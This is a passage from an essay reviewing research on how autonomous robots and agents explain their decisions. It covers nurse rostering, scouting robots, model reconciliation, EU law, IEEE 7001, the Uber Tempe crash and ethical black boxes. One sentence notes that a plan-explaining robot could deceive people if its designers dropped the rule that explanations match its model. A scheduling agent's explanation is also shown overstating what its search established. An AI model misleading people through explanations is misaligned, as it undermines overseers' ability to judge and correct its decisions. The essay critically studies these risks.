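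*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, a more recent review by Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024), also opens with trust. The first search returned 803 results. Filtering by date, language and subject, then reading the papers and applying a ten-question quality check, left 22. Half of these contained no method for evaluating the explanations. This can't be compared directly with the 32% from 2019, because a paper may test a robot without testing its explanations. But it is worrying, since all 22 had passed the quality check, and one of the ten questions was whether the paper had such a method.

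Only four of the 22 papers involved a physical robot, and the rest relied on simulation alone. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that limited space and hardware may have contributed to this, along with the pandemic. Someone watching a simulated robot risks nothing, so most of these experiments were poorly suited to measuring trust. Trust and reliance are not among the common measures in the review, which include how credible, brief and understandable users find an explanation, how many words it contains and how quickly the software produces it.

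*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, from July 2026, repeats the familiar argument that it is crucial for people to be able to trust autonomous agents as they enter cars and medical diagnosis, and that explanations will give users more confidence. It also makes the sensible point that an explanation could show where an agent falls short. The paper's agent draws up rotas for hospital nurses under 20 policies, most of them nurses' preferences. It adds penalty points whenever a rota breaks a policy, with at least six for a short-staffed shift and three for an ignored preference.

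To explain a decision, a program forces the agent to do the opposite and looks at what goes wrong:

1. The user picks a question from a template, such as why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off.
2. The program adds the rule that Zelda may not have that day off, and the agent draws up a new rota.
3. The program finds the policies that the new rota breaks. Here, Zelda wanted her first weekly day off to be a Saturday.
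4. It reports the broken policy in plain English as the reason for the original decision.

The method is contrastive and reruns the agent's own decision-making, much as Debrief did with the simulated pilot in 1994. It can still overstate its findings. Another question was why a nurse called Howard was not on the day shift on 8 February. The program stopped searching for an alternative after five seconds and used the best rota it had found, in which a colleague called Yanni lost her preferred shift. The explanation nevertheless states that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which the program had not established because it had not finished the search. A note warns that other schedules might break different policies, but not that one might break none.

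Twelve people read the explanations of these two decisions. Nine said each explanation made sense on first reading. Five wanted more information about Howard's shift, and one of those five would have preferred the full reasons to the note. Nobody asked the 12 whether they trusted the agent, and none of them had to work the shifts. Seven years after the first workshop, the gap between the stated motive, trust, and what researchers measured was about the same.

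### Research funders

Funding helps explain why the argument persists. Researchers who apply to a programme for trustworthy or explainable systems have to say how their project will serve that goal, and they can easily reuse the same paragraph to open a paper. The argument may still be sincere, but a count of stated motives, like the one in the 2019 review, partly measures what funders asked for.

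Europe has many programmes that fund this research. Sweden's Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program partly supported the review by Anjomshoae and colleagues. Two projects, "Explainable Decision Making in Autonomous Robots" and "Traceability and Explainability in Autonomous Systems for improved Cybersecurity", funded Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues. A panel at the 2021 workshop was devoted to EXPECTATION, a European project on explainable multi-agent recommendation systems.

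In 2020 the UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, set up the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme with £33 million. The University of Southampton led a central hub together with the University of Nottingham and King's College London. Other universities led research centres called nodes. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh led the node on trust, and the others covered responsibility, resilience, security, verifiability, governance and regulation, and how to specify systems whose functions change over time.

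The British programme treated explanation as one of several ways to make a system worth trusting, alongside mathematical proofs that software obeys certain rules, protection against attackers, and clear legal responsibility when something goes wrong. None of its nodes was devoted to explanation. DARPA had started with explanation and asked what it would do for trust, while the British programme started with trustworthiness and let researchers decide where explanations would help. The British approach is arguably closer to what a fire service needs, because an officer would want to know that nobody can hijack the robot's radio link before she worries about how the robot describes its route.

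### What European law requires

Agent researchers often cite the law as a reason to build machines that explain themselves. Anjomshoae and colleagues write that the GDPR underlines a "right to explanations". Sado and colleagues call this right the EU's key recommendation, and add that AI systems "must explain their decisions, actions, or predictions for safety-critical applications". The GDPR governs the use of personal data and contains no such rule about safety-critical systems. Its requirements are narrower than many researchers had assumed and, since a court ruling in 2025, also firmer.

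Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The regulation mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides judges but is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the regulation gave people no right to have a particular decision explained. Other lawyers thought the articles implied one.

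The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the rating. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If Dun & Bradstreet thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

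Much of what the judges asked for would be familiar to researchers on explainable agents. The explanation has to be faithful, because it must describe the principles "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not follow it. The judges also suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a contrastive explanation.

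They required all this so that the customer could use her rights under Article 22, above all the right to contest the decision, rather than to build her trust. On this view an explanation succeeds if it helps her argue with the company, and she may well trust the company less afterwards. Satisfaction ratings and trust questionnaires would therefore be poor tests of whether an explanation meets the legal standard. A better test would be to give people explanations of decisions that contain a mistake and count how many of them find it.

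The ruling does little for the fire officer, because her robot assesses a building and she makes the final decision herself. Human approval does not always take a decision outside the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But the rule protects only the person whom the decision is about. Under the GDPR, job applicants could demand an explanation if the fire service used software to reject them automatically, but a crew that enters a building on a robot's advice could not. It is less clear whether a nurse could demand one for an unwelcome rota, because it isn't obvious that one bad shift affects her significantly enough.

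The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is closer to the concerns of agent researchers. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses on a list, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Three articles are relevant:

| Article | Who benefits | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
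| 13 | The organisation using the system | A system transparent enough for it to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state its accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard the output and stop the system |
| 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a listed system | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision, and of the decision's main elements |

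Article 14 comes closest to the idea of calibrated trust. It requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It is unusual for a statute to treat too much trust as a hazard to design against. But neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires the machine to give reasons for each action, and the instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A manufacturer might satisfy both articles with honest accuracy figures for concrete and brick buildings, a training course and a stop button. Baron thinks this kind of evidence is enough for appropriate trust.

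Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses the system, not from the system itself. A bank could comply by having an employee write a letter, provided the employee knew enough about what the software had done. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as roads and power supplies, or cases where other EU law already grants the same right.

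Many of the systems in research on explainable agents fall outside these rules. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would exempt simulated fighter pilots and army drones. Cars and civil aircraft, including many drones, come mainly under their own safety laws. The act's main requirements are also not yet in force. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

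The workshop's organisers have gradually brought legal questions into the field. In 2019, "Legal aspects" was the last topic listed. By 2022 the proceedings, *Explainable and Transparent AI and Multi-Agent Systems*, had a section on AI and law, and the 2026 call for papers includes work on building compliance into an agent from the start. A designer who does this will need to begin with a specific article of law and the person it protects, because a general legal requirement to explain is too vague to build from.

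### A standard that grades transparency

The most detailed requirements for autonomous machines come from IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It defines transparency separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each audience, it sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so the same robot might have a high level for investigators and a low one for bystanders.

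For users, the levels run roughly as follows, with the scouting robot as the example:

1. The officer has a manual that explains how the robot behaves in various situations.
2. She can also practise with interactive training material, such as a simulator.
3. She can ask the robot why it just did something, and get a brief answer at once.
4. She can ask what it would do in a given situation, for instance if the stairwell were blocked.
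5. It explains its behaviour continuously, and adapts the explanations to what she needs to know.

The robot itself gives explanations only from level 3 up. Level 4 is probably the most useful to someone deciding whether to delegate, because she learns about the mission before it starts. Level 5 might be too much for an officer with ten seconds to listen, and DARPA's experiments had shown that the effort of interpreting explanations can make people perform worse. The standard does not require the highest level. Whoever orders or designs a system decides which level each audience needs and can write it into the specification.

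This makes the standard more practical than a general demand for explainable robots. A fire service could ask for level 4 for its officers and level 1 for passers-by, and an inspector could check whether the manufacturer had delivered both. The inspector would check that the robot answers officers' questions. But the levels set no minimum for how well officers understand the answers or how much the answers help them delegate better, so a manufacturer could claim level 4 for a robot whose answers officers regularly misread.

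## Robots that explain themselves to human teammates

To test whether a robot's explanations make anyone safer, researchers have to team people with a robot that sometimes makes mistakes and observe how the people act.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) gave people a task much like the fire officer's. Each participant worked with a simulated robot to search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again. But the gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, so wearing it everywhere was slow.

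The robot had a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that could spot gunmen and a microphone that picked up conversations. Because these sensors could miss things, the robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. It works like this:

1. The robot starts with a probability that the building is dangerous.
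2. It adjusts the probability after each sensor reading, by an amount that depends on how reliable its model says the sensor is.
3. It estimates what will happen to its teammate's health, and to the time the search takes, if it says "safe" and if it says "dangerous".
4. It scores these outcomes with a reward function, which puts numbers on the mission's goals, and picks the declaration with the higher expected score.

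An example with invented figures shows the effect of a broken sensor. One building in five contains gunmen, and in the robot's model the camera misses them 10% of the time and never gives a false alarm. When the camera shows nobody, the probability of gunmen falls from 20% to about 2%. Then the microphone picks up hostile talk, which is eight times as likely if gunmen are inside, and the probability rises to about 17%. The robot may still report "safe", depending on how its reward function weighs an injury against a delay, but its confidence has dropped from 98% to 83%. If the camera is broken, that drop may be the only warning the teammate gets.

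To explain a decision, the software fills in prewritten sentences from different parts of the model:

| Part of the model | What the sentence tells the teammate |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | How confident the robot is in its verdict |
| Likely outcomes | How likely she is to be injured without the gear |
| Sensor readings | What the detector, camera and microphone picked up |
| Sensor reliability | How often the camera fails to spot gunmen |
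| Rewards | That the gear will protect her but slow her down |

These explanations are faithful because they report the numbers and readings the robot used, but they can still be wrong about the world. For example, a robot whose model doesn't include the camera fault will overstate the camera's reliability.

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 140. Some had a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera, which wrongly called about one building in six safe. The robot gave its confidence, its sensor readings or no explanation, and each participant kept the same robot for three missions. The averages were:

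| | Confidence | Sensor readings | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Recommendations followed | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Successful missions | 97.1% | 93.7% | 52.2% |
| **Reliable robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 6.18 | 6.57 | 6.39 |
| Correct decisions | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
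| Successful missions | 94.7% | 91.7% | 77.4% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved trust, decisions and mission success when the robot was faulty, but made no significant difference when it was reliable, as one would expect when there are no errors to catch.

Going by the trust questionnaires alone, though, the explanations made people worse at matching their trust to the robot's reliability. People who got no explanation trusted the reliable robot much more than the faulty one. Among people who heard the robot's confidence, the two scores were almost the same (6.18 compared with 6.15).

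A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people without explanations followed about 57% of the faulty robot's wrong recommendations and 78% of its right ones, while those who heard how confident the robot was followed about 28% and 96%. This assumes that one recommendation in six was wrong, which may not hold exactly for teams that had to start again. So the reliance of people who heard the robot's confidence matched its performance much better, even though their overall trust was no better matched.

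Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot that explained itself more because it was more useful to them. That seems reasonable, since a robot that was sometimes wrong but warned people well when it was led to about as many correct decisions as one that was never wrong. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, people may have trusted the two robots under different contracts, one to be right about the building and the other to give them enough information to decide for themselves.

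An explanation had to contain something people could act on. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports largely the same data with one more condition, in which the robot described only its detector and camera readings. Participants might work out from these that the camera was unreliable, but when it showed nobody, they still couldn't tell whether to put on the gear. If the robot had also reported its microphone reading, hostile talk would have given them a reason to put it on. With the faulty robot, participants who got the two-sensor explanation succeeded in only 43% of missions, no better than those who got no explanation, and trusted the robot just as little. In the researchers' first analysis, this explanation improved only people's feeling that they understood the robot's decisions.

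People's feeling that they understood the robot was unreliable in other ways too. Those who heard only a percentage also reported understanding how the robot made decisions, although the percentage contained no information about that. A technician could not use the percentage to work out which sensor to repair.

The real gains from explanation may be smaller than those in the table. The people without explanations took part in the first round of the study and those with the successful explanations took part in a second round, so the comparison was not fully randomised. The study also excluded nearly a fifth of the people assigned to the successful explanations because their data were incomplete, but excluded nobody from the groups without explanations. If the excluded people gave up because they found the explanations confusing, the results would overstate how well the explanations worked.

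### What the operator sees

Confidence scores and sensor readings are only two of the things a robot could report. In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed a model of what an operator needs to know about an agent. They called it Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and the model has a matching level for each:

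- **Level 1:** what the agent is doing, including its goals and current plan.
- **Level 2:** why it is doing it, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

At level 1, an agent that directs patrol vehicles around a harbour might say, "I am sending the boat to the north pier." At level 2, it would add that the boat is the fastest vehicle available, and at level 3, that the boat should arrive in four minutes unless the tide turns.

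*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people commanding several kinds of unmanned vehicle. An agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for every mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 63%.

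As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more. Their workload and response times did not increase. DARPA's later studies were less encouraging about the effort involved.

The test favored explanations because the operator had information that the agent lacked. If the agent chooses the boat because it is fastest, and the operator knows that the commander wants it kept in reserve, the agent's reason shows her what the agent has missed. If she didn't know about the commander's wishes either, the same reason would sound convincing and she would probably accept a bad plan.

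Other tests of the model had similar results. According to *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), teams performed better and people calibrated their trust better as transparency increased, both with an infantry squad's ground robot and with an agent managing a group of vehicles. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, reports that trust rose with transparency, but that showing operators the agent's uncertainty did not raise it further. Uncertainty is still worth showing, since Wang's participants made much better decisions with the faulty robot when they knew its level of confidence.

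### Correcting the human's map

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, criticise earlier explanations of plans as a "soliloquy", because the software justified a plan by its own model of the task and ignored what the listener believed. A plan usually puzzles someone because her model differs from the robot's. The paper's method, model reconciliation, looks for the smallest set of corrections to her model that would make the robot's plan the best one.

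More exactly, let *M*<sub>R</sub> be the robot's model and *M*<sub>H</sub> the human's idea of it. A model includes the starting situation, the goals, and the conditions, effects and costs of each action. Write *C*(*π*, *M*) for the cost of plan *π* in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining if

*C*(*π*, *M*<sub>H</sub>) > *C*\*(*M*<sub>H</sub>),

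which means that the human can see a cheaper one. A complete explanation is a set of changes that turns *M*<sub>H</sub> into a new model *M*′ in which

*C*(*π*, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′).

Every change has to agree with the robot's own model. The smallest set that works is called a minimally complete explanation.

The fire officer's robot, for example, is heading for a stairwell. It takes the long corridor, and she wonders why it is going so far out of its way. Her map dates from before the earthquake:

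| | Officer's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, 40 m | Open | Blocked by rubble |
| Side passage, 70 m | Walled off, with a sound floor | Wall collapsed, hole in the floor |
| Long corridor, 90 m | Open | Open |
| Basement door | Working | Jammed |

The maps differ in four ways: the rubble, the collapsed wall, the hole and the jammed door. The software first tries each correction alone. If it adds only the hole, the collapsed wall or the jammed door to the officer's map, the short corridor is still the best route. If it adds only the rubble, the short corridor is blocked. The side passage is still walled off on her map, so the long corridor becomes the best route. The search stops, and the robot tells her that rubble is blocking the short corridor.

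This explanation is short, but it can fail when the officer learns something new. If another crew tells her that the wall has collapsed, she will think the side passage is open. That passage is 20 metres shorter than the long corridor, so the robot will again seem to be making a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind, the minimally monotonic explanation, which still holds whatever else she learns about the robot's model. Here it would mention both the rubble and the hole, but not the basement door.

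Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time, because four differences allow 16 possible maps and ten allow 1,024. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' tests, on a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, the search with ten differences took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours. The method also shortens some explanations more than others. In problems about a planetary rover, one or two of the ten differences were enough, while in problems about deliveries the explanation needed at least four of the five.

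The method assumes the robot already knows what is on the officer's map, and that she can plan as well as it can. The second assumption is reasonable for three corridors but not for a mission with many steps. The method also doesn't prevent the robot from passing on its own errors. If it has mistaken a shadow for rubble, a successful explanation will convince the officer that an open corridor is blocked. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot could also deceive people deliberately if its designers dropped the rule that changes must agree with its model.

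In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people using maps of a disaster site. In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's inaccurate map. Those who could mark as much as they liked usually marked every difference. Those who had to keep to the minimum mostly produced minimally complete explanations, so people can explain this way but don't necessarily do so by default. Many also added notes in their own words, for instance to compare the costs of different routes. Participants were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

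In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, but lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. People who asked for explanations usually judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, every participant could ask for explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. The robot also never proposed a route that was impossible to follow, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would trust it less if it were less trustworthy.

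A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the human expects. In the second experiment, this was expensive:

| The robot's plan | Average cost | Map corrections to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Best on its own map | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the human's map | 16 | None |

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort of checking a route and partly to a scoring system that made people cautious.

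Two explanations of the same length may also differ in value to the listener. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that there can be several smallest sets of corrections, and that users preferred some to others that were equivalent in theory. A designer therefore can't choose among these sets by counting corrections.

### What the pooled studies show

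Each of these experiments tested one simulated system on a fairly small number of people. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have much larger samples, but they mostly cover AI systems that give advice rather than robots.

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This is fairly weak, although they call it moderate. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both followed a bell curve, someone who found a system more explainable than average would have about a 56% chance of also trusting it more than average.

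Most of the studies (60) measured trust with questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation therefore describes how much people trusted a system, not whether their trust matched its performance, and it can't show that explanation caused the trust. Wang's participants said they understood the reliable robot better than the faulty one, by 5.84 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale, although both robots gave the same kinds of explanation. This may be because people who are pleased with a machine rate it higher on everything.

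Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked at decisions instead of trust. He combined results from 27 articles in which people chose between categories. People performed better with explained AI advice than with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with the same kind of advice without explanations (7,706 participants), so most of the benefit came from the advice. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the important factors, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the result.

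Haag's second comparison tests calibrated trust better than a questionnaire would, even though he did not measure trust. If two groups get equally good advice, the group with explanations can do better by accepting more of the good advice or rejecting more of the bad. The small difference between the groups suggests that explanations usually don't help people much with either.

This contrasts with Wang's experiment, where hearing how confident the faulty robot was raised the share of correct decisions by 20 percentage points. Part of the difference may be real, since her robot's mistakes left clues that a teammate could use, which many AI explanations lack. But Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Unequal dropout and groups recruited at different times are common sources of bias, so it would be unwise to expect an effect as large as Wang's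 from a new robot.

Explanations can also make people rely too much on a machine. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls it a false assumption that explanations calibrate trust. It cites experimental evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't judge its content. In a neuroradiology study it describes, detailed and fluent reasons from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to its recommendations even when those were wrong. The paper recommends making users do some checking themselves, for example by asking them why the AI might be mistaken.

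Explanations don't always have this effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied on the AI too much when its answers were hard to check, and explanations reduced this when they made checking easier than solving the maze alone. By this reasoning, "rubble is blocking the short corridor" is a good explanation if the officer can look at a photograph of the rubble. Without one, she has to trust the robot about the rubble as well as the route.

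*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests a different remedy, adapting explanations to the user's current trust in the AI. The AI gives reasons for its answer when trust is low and reasons against it when trust is high. In experiments with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A robot using this method would need to track its teammate's trust during a mission without relying on questionnaires, which a fire officer would have no time to fill in.

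## Self-driving cars that must explain decisions made in traffic

A car in traffic can't stop and wait while someone works out why it made a decision, the way the fire officer's robot can in a corridor. The car is often reacting to other people, such as a driver who cuts in or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Its software has to predict what these people will do, usually without being able to ask them, so a full explanation covers those predictions as well as the car's goal.

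### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published their findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software had logged how it classified the woman and where it predicted she would go, so they could follow the last six seconds step by step:

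| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
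| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, and the system reported no faults. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history, even though she was walking across the road the whole time. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

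The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard needlessly, so it had designed the software to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The software did not alert the operator during that second. By the end of it, the car could not avoid the pedestrian within the braking limits Uber had set. In such cases the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

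The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. She had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact, and she was looking down from six seconds until one second before it. The investigators call this a typical effect of automation complacency, a form of overtrust. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which may have taught her to expect few problems.

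The operator could not have taken in a sentence of explanation in 1.2 seconds, but a plain warning might have helped if it had come earlier, when the software kept changing its classification of something ahead. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Uber would still have had to decide how often to sound such a warning, since changing classifications of harmless objects would set off many false alarms.

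Briefing the operator better on the software's weaknesses might not have saved the woman either, because investigators ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor. After the crash, Uber put a second employee in each car and installed a camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Uber's engineers could have made more use of an explanation, well before the crash. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks. A faithful explanation of how the software handled one of them might have revealed that it was discarding that person's earlier positions. Uber's later software keeps an object's history when its classification changes, and allows for pedestrians crossing mid-block.

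The pedestrian had the most at stake. The IEEE 7001 standard includes bystanders among the people to whom a machine should be transparent, but braking would have helped her more than any message from the car.

### The ethical black box

The investigators got most of their evidence from Uber, including a playback of the sensor data. They could check the car's speed and movements against the Volvo's own recording modules, but those modules did not show how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian.

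The year before the crash, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the machine's internal state. They argued that investigators need such a record to find out why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust autonomous systems without the transparency it provides.

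Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, say the recorder should also store the high-level decisions of the robot's AI, with the date and time, in a unit rugged enough to survive an accident. They note that a flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while the recorder in an ordinary car may keep as little as 30 seconds. They expect self-driving cars, healthcare robots and toys to need separate standards. So far, the work has concentrated on machines other than self-driving cars. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, had volunteers act out an accident and investigate it with the recorder's data.

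The law already requires something more limited for road vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can stay in lane without the driver's attention. These cars must record when the system is switched on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. They don't have to record how the software classified nearby objects, which was the most revealing part of the Tempe log.

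A recorder alone doesn't explain an accident. In an invented case from the 2020 paper, an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to call for help. The log shows that the robot had lost its connection to the home's other sensors and that its own sensors were producing bad data, but not why. The cleaner provides the likely reason for the bad data when she mentions that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week.

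Recorders also raise the question of who may use the data. In an Oxford Robotics Institute project on black boxes for autonomous vehicles, the recorders are expected to support both a no-blame safety culture and legal investigations, which can conflict. US law keeps NTSB reports out of civil claims for damages, and aviation investigators generally keep safety inquiries separate from questions of liability so that people will speak openly. A company that expects its recordings to be used as evidence against it has a reason to record as little as the rules allow.

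Most passengers will never see a black box's data. If the device makes them trust self-driving cars more, it will probably be because they trust the investigators, much as air passengers do. Winfield and Jirotka's prediction is plausible, but the comparison with aviation does not test it.

A recording of a robot's ethical reasoning shows what came before a wrong decision, but not which of those things made the difference. To find that out, an investigator has to ask what would have happened without each of them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) is therefore too optimistic in claiming that such a recording would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot made the decision.

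Volvo and Uber each tried to answer such questions about the Tempe crash with simulations. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which detected and correctly classified her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had made several changes by then, so the result doesn't show which of them would have been enough to prevent the crash.

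### Replaying the traffic

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this kind of question into a method for explaining everyday driving. Their system, CEMA, works in four steps:

1. It goes back in the recorded traffic to a moment before the action that the passenger asked about.
2. It simulates what happens next many times. In each replay, the other vehicles get destinations and routes drawn at random from a prediction of what they might do, and the car's own planning software responds.
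3. It notes what each vehicle did in each replay and whether the car took the action, then measures which factors went with the action most strongly.
4. It puts the strongest factors into an English sentence.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a passenger asks why her car braked. The software runs 100 replays, and another car cuts in on 50 of them. Her car brakes in 45 of those 50, and in 5 of the 50 where nobody cuts in. The effect of the cut-in is

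45/50 − 5/50 = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The car brakes in 26 of the 50 replays with a lorry in the next lane and in 24 of the 50 without one, a difference of only 0.04 in braking rate. The explanation mentions the cut-in and leaves out the lorry.

CEMA's actual calculation uses logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the weight of each factor while taking the others into account. This matters when factors overlap, since a car that cuts in is often also slowing down.

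CEMA also looks for the purpose of an action. It compares the rewards that the car collects in replays with the action and in replays without it:

Δ<sub>r</sub> = *E*[*r* | action] − *E*[*r* | no action],

where *r* is one type of reward, such as a short journey time or a smooth ride, and *E* is its average. The type with the largest difference becomes the stated purpose. In one test, a passenger asks why the car will change lanes, and CEMA answers that this will reduce the time to the goal. When she asks why, it adds that the vehicle in front will be slower, because it is going to decelerate and turn right.

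Debrief, the 1994 program that explained a simulated pilot's decisions, removed facts one at a time, so it missed reasons when either of two facts was enough to produce the same decision. Replaying the scene many times with facts removed at random can catch these reasons. Suppose a car brakes whenever a pedestrian or a cyclist is in the road, and each appears independently in half the replays. The car brakes in every replay with the pedestrian and in half of those without, so the pedestrian's effect is the difference, 0.5. The cyclist's effect is the same.

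CEMA ranks factors by how often they occur together with the action, so if the car brakes and the driver behind it brakes in response, that driver's braking could look like a cause. CEMA reduces this problem by separating what happened before the action from what happened during and after it, but the weights for the later period can still mix causes with consequences.

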